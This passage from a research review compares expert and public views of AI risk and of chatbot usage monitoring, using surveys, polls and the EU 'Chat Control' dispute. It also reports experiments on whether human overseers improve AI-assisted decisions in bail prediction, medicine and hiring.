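Petrova describes a further analysis in which the researchers grouped the scenarios by how people had rated them. One cluster contained supportive systems, such as health monitors, which both experts and the public generally approved of. The other contained systems that act independently and exercise power, such as by making decisions about politics or warfare, and the public was quicker than the experts to see these as a severe threat. Oversight tools could fall into either cluster. A scanner that passes a worrying message to a human reviewer resembles the supportive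 systems, while one that bans the user or calls the police by itself is more like the independent ones. If the pattern also holds for oversight tools, the public's view of a scanner should depend a good deal on whether a person makes the final decision.

### How much each group counts risk

One reason people who agree about the facts can still disagree about a tool is that they give risk and benefit different weights. Brauner and colleagues estimated these weights by regression, a statistical method that finds the formula that best predicts one measurement from others. They averaged each person's ratings across the 15 scenarios, then predicted the person's average for overall value from the averages for risk and benefit. With ratings running from −1 to +1, the formulas were:

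Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

AI researchers: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

The public gives risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the AI researchers give it about a third as much. The first number in each formula is the predicted verdict of someone who rates both risk and benefit at the midpoint.

Suppose a member of the public and an AI researcher both rate a chatbot scanner as fairly useful (0.5) and as risky as the scale allows (1.0). The public's formula gives −0.036 − 0.361 + 0.352, or about −0.05. The AI researchers' formula gives −0.101 − 0.195 + 0.312, or about +0.02. The member of the public would be slightly against the scanner and the researcher slightly in favour, although they agree about its risk and benefit.

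The two formulas give results with opposite signs only when the ratings are fairly extreme. At a benefit of 0.4 and a risk of 0.9, both results are negative, −0.08 for the public and −0.03 for the AI researchers. For a useful tool with little risk, the AI researchers' formula gives a less favourable result than the public's because it starts from a lower value and gives benefit slightly less weight. At a benefit of 0.5 and a risk of −0.5, it gives +0.31, against +0.50 for the public.

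Different weights therefore explain very little of the overall disagreement. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the AI researchers' formula gives −0.20, the same as the public's actual average verdict. The AI researchers' verdict was more favourable because they saw less risk and, more importantly, more benefit. With the public's weights, the gap in perceived benefit moves the verdict by 0.14 and the gap in perceived risk moves it by 0.06. If people judge scanners as they judge AI in general, a company seeking support for a scanner might do better to show that it prevents attacks than to argue that it is harmless.

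The AI researchers also may not really discount risk. In an appendix, Brauner and colleagues repeat the analysis using each scenario's average ratings instead of each person's. In that analysis, both groups rated riskier scenarios lower to a similar degree, with risk weighted at −0.48 for the AI researchers and −0.50 for the public. People who saw more risk in AI generally also tended to think worse of it generally, but this link was weaker among the AI researchers. Petrova's summary that a high expectation of risk "barely moved the needle" for experts therefore fits the comparison between people but not between scenarios.

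The regression also does not show that people judge AI's overall value by weighing risk against benefit. People who dislike AI may rate its risk high and its benefit and overall value low because of that dislike. This seems more common among the public, where people who saw more risk usually saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the AI researchers). The pattern is broadly consistent with Sjöberg's argument that attitudes shape perceived risk. If he is right, reassuring people about a scanner's accuracy may change their risk ratings very little, because the ratings reflect a dislike that has other causes.

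### Agreement about control in the American survey

Pew Research Center's survey is larger than the German one and has a much better sample of the public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, drawn from a standing panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 US-based specialists who had written or presented work for any of 21 AI conferences. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so Pew's "AI experts" are a more varied group than the German survey's. The experts' answers represent only those who replied, since nobody has a reliable count of all AI experts to weight them against.

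Pew found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally. Among the public, 24% thought so, 43% expected harm and a third were unsure. Gender doesn't explain the difference. Men were more hopeful than women in both groups, but women among the experts were still more likely to expect a positive effect (36%) than men among the public (22%).

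The experts were not more optimistic about everything. They were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), perhaps because they knew more about self-driving vehicles. On several questions about the control of AI, the two groups gave nearly the same answers:

| Pew's question | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
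| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Have little or no confidence that government will regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Have little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Are highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

Many of the experts must therefore have thought both that AI would be good for the country and that the government was likely to regulate it too lightly. These views are compatible, just as someone can look forward to new medicines and want them strictly tested. The experts' optimism does not mean that they see little need for oversight.

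People who agree on wanting "more control" may still disagree about particular tools. Usage monitoring gives a company more control over what people do with its chatbot and leaves those people with less. Like the novelist and the parent, two people who gave Pew the same answer could want opposite changes to a scanner.

University and company experts differed in their confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and the gap between them was far larger than the gap between experts as a whole and the public. Of the experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, almost exactly the same share as the public, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups of experts had similar confidence in government, so the company experts do not simply trust institutions more.

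Company experts may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see. They may also find it uncomfortable to distrust their own industry, or people who trust companies may be more willing to work for them. Pew's figures fit all three explanations, as well as Sjöberg's finding that experts give lower ratings to risks they are responsible for managing. However, Pew asked about companies in general, and most of these experts probably do not run oversight tools. A panel of academics and a panel of company staff could easily give different advice on whether a chatbot company should police its own users, and each could describe its advice as expert opinion.

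Pew's 2024 survey is still the standard source for comparing expert and public optimism about AI. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index relied on it for that comparison. The gaps between experts and the public were widest for medical care, schools, jobs and the economy, and smaller for criminal justice, the area closest to a decision to report a chatbot user to the police.

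### A newer comparison with a weaker sample

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry with 212 members of the public. They collected the answers in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Most participants were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. Such a sample can be used to check whether the gap between specialists and others also appears among a different set of people, but not to estimate what share of any country's population holds a view.

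In the public group, 83% said AI's present effect on society was negative, as did 46% of the practitioners. When asked about the longer term, such as the next ten years, 77% of the public group and 51% of the practitioners gave a negative answer. Only a third of the practitioners had a favourable view of the long-term effect, compared with 56% of the experts in Pew's survey. Opinion may have soured between 2024 and 2025, but the two surveys also differed in their countries, recruitment and wording, so the comparison isn't enough to establish a change.

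Loakman and Lin asked whether AI companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts, without explicit informed consent. 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners said no, while 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest that a conflict of interest may partly explain the difference, because easy access to data helps practitioners do research and build products, which advances their careers.

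Usage monitoring raises a similar question about consent, since users rarely negotiate what a company may read. But a company trains models on people's writing to improve its product, whereas it scans conversations partly to protect others from harm, so someone could reasonably object to the first and accept the second. In the German ratings, AI researchers viewed surveillance more negatively than the public did, which makes it doubtful that AI specialists are generally relaxed about privacy.

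### Fear of AI and demand for oversight

Surveys about AI in general can't show whether people who fear it will welcome tools that oversee it, because people can rate AI as high-risk for different reasons. Someone who fears that AI agents will escape human control has a reason to want monitors and off switches, but someone who fears that AI will know everything about them has a reason to object to a scanner, which may itself be an AI model reading their messages.

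*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across the two surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance in the coming decades, 72% supported rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, and 52% supported auditing hiring systems for bias. Some officials must therefore have both expected AI to bring more surveillance and wanted more checks on AI.

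Respondents' fears and support for regulation rose together. Between the two surveys, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative grew from 35% to 55%, and the share who wanted government to regulate AI grew from 56% to 74%. ChatGPT came out in that period, and the attention it received may have increased both. This is modest evidence that fear of AI increases demand for oversight in general, but little evidence about demand for usage monitoring, which many people might count as more surveillance.

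The closest thing to a matched comparison of expert and public attitudes to an oversight tool is a 2024 study by Jensen and colleagues, summarised by Brauner and colleagues. They interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups widely supported human oversight, particularly where the stakes are high, as in healthcare. The study was small, and people can support human oversight without believing that it works. The experts, for example, might have expected overseers to miss many errors.

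Surveys also differ in whose risk they cover. Brauner and colleagues asked participants about risk to themselves and, separately, risk to society, but analysed only the first because the answers were so similar. Pew found a much bigger difference when it asked 11,004 Americans about AI at work. According to Communications of the ACM, 62% expected a major impact on workers in general, but only 28% expected one on themselves. The distinction could also matter for a chatbot scanner, since someone who never uses chatbots might see no personal risk in scanning but still think it bad for society.

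Even a precise measure of how much risk people see in AI would poorly predict how much oversight they want. Democrats and Republicans among the local officials held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, but in 2023, 84% of the Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI, compared with 68% of the Republicans.

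## Polls and vignette experiments on tools that watch AI users

Most Canadians want the law to require chatbot companies to report users who break the law, while most Americans object to AI monitoring when a question mentions the lack of a warrant. The same person could easily hold both views, because the questions differ in who is monitored, by whom and why. A single poll is therefore a poor guide to how much monitoring the public would accept. Comparing several helps to show what people respond to and what pollsters tend to leave out, above all false alarms, which many security researchers consider the main problem.

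### Reporting criminals or watching everyone

The month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Angus Reid Institute, a Canadian polling organisation, surveyed 4,005 adults from its online panel for *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026). It asked whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to tell the authorities in "situations like this", in which someone uses a chatbot to discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics. Of the respondents, 32% said yes, even if the activity is only potentially illegal, and 45% said yes, but only if it is illegal. 9% wanted no such requirement and 15% were unsure.

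In total, 77% chose one of the first two answers, which both favour some duty to report but would lead to very different rules. Much talk about violence is potentially illegal, including the novelist's draft of a school shooting, so police could receive an enormous number of reports under the first rule. The second rule requires the company to know whether a crime has taken place, which its reviewers often can't tell. People who chose it may have imagined a user who was plainly guilty.

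Age made a large difference. Among men, 17% of those under 35 wanted companies to report potentially illegal activity, compared with 43% of those aged 55 and over. Among women, the figures were 25% and 46%. Younger people may be more wary because they are more likely to be monitored. In the United States, at least, adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). But the Canadian poll did not ask people for their reasons.

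A few weeks earlier, the polling company Morning Consult had asked 1,976 American adults about government surveillance. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned the poll during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's AI, and published it as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Seventy percent of respondents agreed that AI monitoring of Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches.

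That figure measures what people think the law forbids or should forbid, and it is weak evidence of how they view a company scanning its own chatbot. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, and a private company normally needs no warrant to read what its customers type. The question also mentioned the missing warrant, which gave respondents a reason to object.

Verasight's *A slim majority say apps should monitor users and report crime* covers a 2023 survey of 2,000 American adults, and YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) covers a June 2026 survey of 1,003 adult U.S. citizens.

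| Pollster or sponsor | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Angus Reid Institute | A legal duty on AI companies to report illegal, or even potentially illegal, activity | 77% in favour |
| Verasight | Online services monitoring people's behaviour and reporting crime to the police | 51% in favour, 49% against |
| ITIF | AI-powered mass surveillance | 30% necessary for safety, 54% too dangerous |
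| YouGov | Collecting and analysing Americans' phone and internet data to fight terrorism and crime | 20% justified, 59% an unnecessary intrusion |

Support falls from 77% when the question is about an offender whom a company has already noticed to 20% when it is about the data of a whole population. The polls also differ in country, date and method, so wording can't account for all of that fall. For example, Verasight's published results have no "not sure" category, whereas 21% of YouGov's respondents chose that option. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and give each half a different version of the question, and no such test is reported for any of the four polls.

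### The target and the watcher

YouGov's poll gives better evidence about how the target of monitoring affects opinion because the same people judged every group. Asked whether it was acceptable for the US government to monitor the online activity of various groups, 75% said yes for suspected terrorists, 69% for suspected domestic extremists, 24% for US citizens and 17% for pregnant women. Seeing the groups in one list may have encouraged respondents to contrast them, but the 51-point gap between suspected terrorists and citizens is too large for that alone to explain.

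Usage monitoring is hard to classify as either watching terrorists or watching citizens. A chatbot company usually has no list of suspects, so it scans everybody's conversations to find a few people worth suspecting. A person who approves of watching terrorists but disapproves of watching citizens therefore approves of the purpose of the scanning but rejects its method. How that person answers a poll may depend on whether the question describes the purpose or the method.

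Americans make a similar distinction for most kinds of data. In a YouGov poll, 61% said the government should be allowed to monitor a citizen's text messages only while investigating that person for a crime, 25% said never, and 5% said always. In ITIF's poll, 46% would allow government AI surveillance only of specific targets and with a warrant. Neither question covered scanning by private companies, but the answers suggest that many people want monitoring to require some grounds for suspicion.

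The identity of the watcher also mattered, though less than the target. In YouGov's poll, 35% thought technology companies should always or usually hand over customers' data when the FBI asks for it, compared with 27% for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The share saying "never" was 16% for the FBI and 31% for ICE. When a poll question mentions only the "government", respondents could be thinking of either agency.

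People's opinion of whoever is watching can also change when a different party takes power. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose by 20 points to 74% between 2024 and February 2026, as a Republican administration replaced a Democratic one. Among Republicans, the share fell from 70% to 61%. A law that lets the authorities decide what companies must report could therefore gain one group's trust and lose another's even if its text stays the same.

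In the same survey of 5,119 Americans, 71% expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, 10% expected little difference and 3% expected it to become more secure (Pew Research Center, *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure*, 2026). Most of the other 16% or so were unsure. Like the fears of AI in the matched surveys, this worry could make people want more monitoring or less, depending on whether they were thinking of hackers or the chatbot company.

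### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s, could explain why people approve of one use of information and object to another. The theory defines privacy as information moving in ways that fit the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy. A patient who describes a symptom to a doctor expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but would be shocked if the doctor told the patient's employer the same thing, because that would break the norms of medicine.

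The theory describes any movement of information by five features:

- what kind of information it is
- whom it is about
- who sends it
- who receives it
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it moves, such as consent or confidentiality

Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow of information unacceptable. When a chatbot company refers a user to the police, the recipient changes from software to a stranger and then to an officer. The terms also change, because the user wrote to get help or pass the time, while the officer reads the words as possible evidence.

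Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, used the theory to design an experiment with 300 Americans who use ChatGPT at least monthly. Each participant read 30 vignettes in which someone had shared the participant's own ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: who received the conversations, in which country, for what purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the participant had consented to or known about the sharing, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether personally identifying information had been removed. One vignette might involve a hospital in the United States assessing mental health, and the next an insurance company in China personalising advertising. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, which produced 9,000 judgments on each scale.

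Because the details varied independently, the researchers could estimate each one's effect on the ratings while controlling for the other six. The table gives the three safeguards they tested and the two comparisons closest to usage monitoring.

| Change in the vignette | Concern | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| User not told of the collection, instead of asked for consent beforehand | +2.4 | −4.2 |
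| Identifying information left in, instead of removed | +2.3 | −2.0 |
| Conversations not anonymised | +1.1 (could be chance) | −1.4 |
| Government agency receives them, instead of a hospital | +0.7 (could be chance) | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Purpose is fighting terrorism, instead of improving users' experience | +0.5 (could be chance) | −1.4 (could be chance) |

Only the safeguards had detectable effects. The recipient, country, purpose and type of conversation did not, although under the theory all such features should matter. Tran and colleagues had expected more concern about insurers, big technology companies and China.

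Even the detectable effects were small. Average concern across all the vignettes was 67. Predicted concern was still 62 in the model's baseline case, in which a US hospital received the conversations with the user's consent, anonymised and without identifying information. Removing all three safeguards raises it only to 68 (62.4 + 2.4 + 1.1 + 2.3). Participants apparently disliked the sharing itself, even with safeguards.

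Participants who were only told about the collection gave almost the same ratings as those who were asked for consent, differing by 0.2 points in concern and 0.4 in appropriateness. This matters for companies that scan chats because they can't ask a possible attacker for permission to call the police, but they can tell all their users beforehand that they scan. In YouGov's poll, 79% supported requiring online platforms to notify users when government agencies request their data, although such a notice could warn a suspect during a live investigation.

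The purpose made no difference here, although targets made a large difference in YouGov's poll. One likely reason is that the conversations always belonged to the participant, who presumably had no plans for terrorism. No vignette mentioned a threat or a person in danger. The experiment therefore measures how people feel about others receiving an innocent user's data, which is how harmless users encounter a scanner, not how they would judge the referral of somebody who had threatened a school.

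Averages may also hide opposite reactions. If Democrats became more concerned when a government agency received the data and Republicans became less concerned, the average could barely change. Some participants may also have stopped paying attention to the details after a dozen nearly identical paragraphs and given a habitual answer, which would shrink every effect. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to data sharing regardless of the recipient or purpose, or may care about distinctions that the vignettes did not include.

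The participants behaved less cautiously than their ratings suggested. Most (82%) considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average participants doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their finances. So continued use of a chatbot is weak evidence that its users approve of how the company handles what they write.

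### The EU proposal to scan private messages

In one long-running dispute, specialists have seen more danger in a monitoring tool than the public has. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which critics call Chat Control, that could oblige online services to detect child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. The proposal mainly concerns messages between people, not conversations with chatbots, but the scanning works in much the same way and some of it relies on AI.

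The proposal covered three tasks of increasing difficulty. Finding known images means comparing files with a database of images that the authorities have already confirmed. Finding new images requires a classifier to judge pictures that nobody has checked. Detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, requires software to interpret a conversation. The original plan also included end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

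For *Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023), the European Commission surveyed 26,270 people across the EU in the summer of 2023. Of these, 78% supported the proposed law on online child sexual abuse. Detecting abuse in messages on platforms that posed a significant risk had 87% support, and 83% supported it even in encrypted messages. When asked to compare the ability to detect child abuse with the right to online privacy, 60% put detection first, 36% ranked the two equally, and 2% put privacy first.

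Many scientists reached the opposite conclusion. A reply to the responsible EU commissioner, published by Euronews (2023) in July 2023, argued that no existing technology could reliably detect new abuse images or grooming and that AI-based detection would always flag huge numbers of innocent people. In September 2025, nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries signed an open letter against a revised draft, as Help Net Security reports in *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. The draft no longer covered text or audio, only images and web links. In a passage Muffett quotes in *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, the researchers still argued that no filter could detect known and new images among hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy.

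Another letter had 594 signatories by 1 December 2026, all with a relevant doctorate or equivalent distinction, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). Alvy's *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros* (2026) reports that more than 650 people had signed by the next day, and that the signatories warned of "millions of false alarms".

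The signatures on a letter show that hundreds of qualified people object to scanning, but not what share of their field agrees with them, because supporters of scanning had nothing to sign. Specialists in child protection have written letters of their own. In February 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, joined 108 other organisations in asking for an ambitious law (IWF, 2026). It considers matching known images effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. Experts on detection software and experts on abuse therefore disagree in these letters, and each group warns mainly about the danger it sees in its own work, which is harm from the tool for the computer scientists and undetected abuse for the charities.

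The Eurobarometer also has weaknesses. The Commission department in charge of the proposal requested it. Respondents learned that detection tools help to rescue victims and bring offenders to justice, and that the tools might affect privacy. The report's summary of these explanations doesn't mention how often the tools flag innocent people. According to its archive record, the European Commission's *Flash Eurobarometer 532 (Protection of Children against Online Sexual Abuse)*, the survey also used an online quota sample, in which the pollster recruits set numbers of people from various groups instead of drawing names at random. Even so, these flaws are unlikely to have turned a minority into 78%.

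Support varied little from task to task, with 89% of respondents backing tools that find known images, 85% backing AI tools that find new ones and 84% backing AI tools that detect grooming. Computer scientists consider tools for the last two tasks far less reliable, yet public support for them was only four or five points lower. Either respondents did not know how much reliability differs, or they thought the purpose important enough to outweigh the errors. Telling them the error rates and asking again would show which explanation is right.

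Negotiators have moved some way towards the scientists' position. By late November 2026, they had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Companies may still choose to scan unencrypted messages under a temporary law, which the EU extended in July until 3 April 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

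The remaining argument is over whose messages companies may search. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a choice between letting services scan all users voluntarily and requiring them to scan suspects. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament insists on targeted searches approved by a judge, while the Commission and the member states' governments disagree. Parliament would also limit searches to known material, but at least nine governments want to include new images and grooming. The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss their position on 2 December, and the next round of talks was set for 8 December.

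Most Americans took a position similar to Parliament's when YouGov offered them monitoring of people under investigation as a separate option. The Eurobarometer's main questions tied scanning to risky platforms, not to suspected individuals. Its large majorities therefore don't show whether Europeans would prefer scanning everybody's messages or only those of suspects.

### False alarms and function creep

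A poll question can be accurate and still leave out false alarms, and most people will assume that a tool for finding criminals works as intended. In an invented example, Europeans send a billion unencrypted images a day, and a scanner wrongly flags one in every 10,000 innocent ones. A pollster could truthfully describe the scanner as correct about 99.99% of innocent images or as wrongly flagging about 100,000 of them a day. The first description would probably win more support.

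Some laypeople may also believe that innocent people have little to fear from a search. YouGov asked whether people would let the government read their messages if it were investigating them for a crime they had not committed. In response, 46% said they would, 34% said they would not and 20% were unsure. Those who would agree might be confident that the truth would clear them, or might expect a refusal to look guilty. People who are confident of being cleared have little reason to see a false alarm as a serious harm. A security researcher who expects millions of false alarms will count the reviewers' time, the exposure of private photographs and the occasional wrongful accusation.

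Function creep is the gradual expansion of a tool's use beyond its original purpose. It is easy to miss in a poll because the question specifies one purpose, whether terrorism, child abuse or a mass shooting, and respondents judge the tool as if that purpose were permanent. The Canadian question has this problem in a different form, because a duty to report whatever is "illegal" grows or shrinks whenever lawmakers change the criminal law, even if the scanning rule stays the same.

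Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Most accepted the privacy risks because the answers were useful, but questions about abortion made them more worried about their safety, including surveillance and prosecution. A dozen states have banned abortion fully since the US Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to it in 2022, so the same question to a chatbot could have quite different consequences before and after the ruling if somebody passed it to the authorities. The sample is too small to measure how common this fear is, but it shows how a user who accepts monitoring for one purpose may fear it for another.

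Many people worry about misuse when pollsters raise it. Among YouGov's respondents, 72% were very or somewhat concerned that the government could use surveillance powers against political opponents or to suppress dissent. A quarter said they had held back a post or message because they feared government monitoring. So when a poll names only a popular purpose for a scanner, people who support it may be supporting a tool that could never be used for anything else.

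Questions that stress privacy rarely mention the crimes that monitoring might prevent. YouGov included this benefit when it asked whether people would give up more privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism; 34% said they would, 38% said they would not and 28% were unsure. But the question left out how much privacy they would lose and how many crimes it would prevent, which people would need to know to decide.

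## Experiments on whether human oversight works as well as people expect

Most Americans want a person to have the final say when AI is used in war, and most want a legal right to deal with a person in medicine, court and government offices. In experiments, people who see an AI system's advice usually do better than people working without it, but often do worse than the system alone. They accept some of its mistakes and overrule some of its correct answers. Whether the public is wrong to want human oversight therefore depends on whether people want it for accuracy or for something else.

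### What people ask for

In the Morning Consult poll that ITIF commissioned in February 2026, 79% of American adults, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans, said that a person must always have the final say over the use of lethal force. Three-quarters of adults said AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found similar demand in civilian life in a survey of 2,122 American adults. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in government, 76% in legal proceedings, and 79% both in medical care and whenever an AI "decides against you". Daily users of AI also wanted regulation, which surprised the researchers.

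The two surveys concern different jobs. An officer who approves a strike checks the machine before anything happens, while a benefits official steps in afterwards, and only if somebody complains. Most experiments have tested something like the officer's job, in which a person sees the machine's advice and then decides.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. People show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, when they reject or discount a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgment. They often do this after seeing the machine make a mistake they would have forgiven in a person.

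*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

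In another experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but that seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. Training people to trust AI less would therefore have helped the first group but harmed the radiologists.

### Predicting which defendants will break bail

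Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how well people use the risk scores that some American courts consult when deciding whom to release before trial. They recruited 554 laypeople online. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants, drawn from a set of 500, and estimated the chance that each one would be arrested again or miss a court date if released. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate. All the defendants had been released, so Green and Chen knew the outcomes.

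Each estimate's score was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. An estimate of a 30% chance of a violation scored 0.91 if the defendant kept to the terms and 0.51 if not.

| | People alone | People shown the algorithm's estimate | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False alarms | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

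People improved when they saw the algorithm's estimate, but they would have done even better by copying it. The task was also harder than the scores suggest. About 30% of the defendants in the larger group that the 500 came from had broken the terms. If the rate was the same among the 500, answering "30%" every time would have scored about 0.79, slightly more than people scored with the algorithm's help.

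The participants could not judge their own performance or the algorithm's. Those who were more confident did worse, and participants' ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than the one people reached unaided, it influenced predictions about Black defendants 26% more than predictions about white defendants. The usual defence of such scores is that a judge can tell when to ignore them, but the participants showed no sign of that skill. Judges might use the scores better, because they have training and experience that the participants lacked.

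### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers reported differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

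The averages combine opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Showing people explanations of the AI's advice, or its level of confidence, made no clear difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

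If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 12% of the hotel reviews (0.45 × 0.27), so a person who always knew when to trust the AI could reach 88% accuracy. The same calculation gives 95% for the birds. Participants came close to the limit on the birds but fell far short on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

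If so, human oversight works best on the tasks where people need AI least. Accuracy also becomes a weaker reason for oversight as AI improves, because more tasks resemble the hotel reviews.

### Physicians and language models

Trials with physicians show a similar problem and some progress in solving it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians.

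In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers then changed how physicians and the AI worked together. The physician and a customised GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the model then wrote a comparison of their opinions. Among the 70 physicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% before any AI help. The AI alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%), which was not clearly different from either group's score. The new procedure therefore removed most of the loss from adding a physician, but the study did not show that physicians improved on the AI alone. The AI's opinion was also less independent than planned, because it seemed to draw on the physician's answers when it had them.

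People trained to use AI can still do worse when it makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

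Results look better when the AI is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists were more accurate with AI help and adopted a harmful AI error in only 0.2% of readings. That figure could be low because the pathologists caught most of the errors or because the AI made few. Half the cases in the trial in Pakistan contained an error, so that trial measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often they would receive it.

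More recent evidence also suggests that physicians do better with AI than without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews from 2026 in which physicians with language models did better on average than physicians alone, though the effects varied widely and the studies had a substantial risk of bias. These comparisons can help a hospital decide whether to give its doctors AI. To decide whether a doctor should check what the AI has already done, the hospital would need a comparison with the AI alone.

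### Overseers and discrimination

Lawmakers often want human oversight to prevent discrimination, which accuracy scores may not measure. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a large experiment on this, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking then chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals earned more if a person they had chosen had done well.

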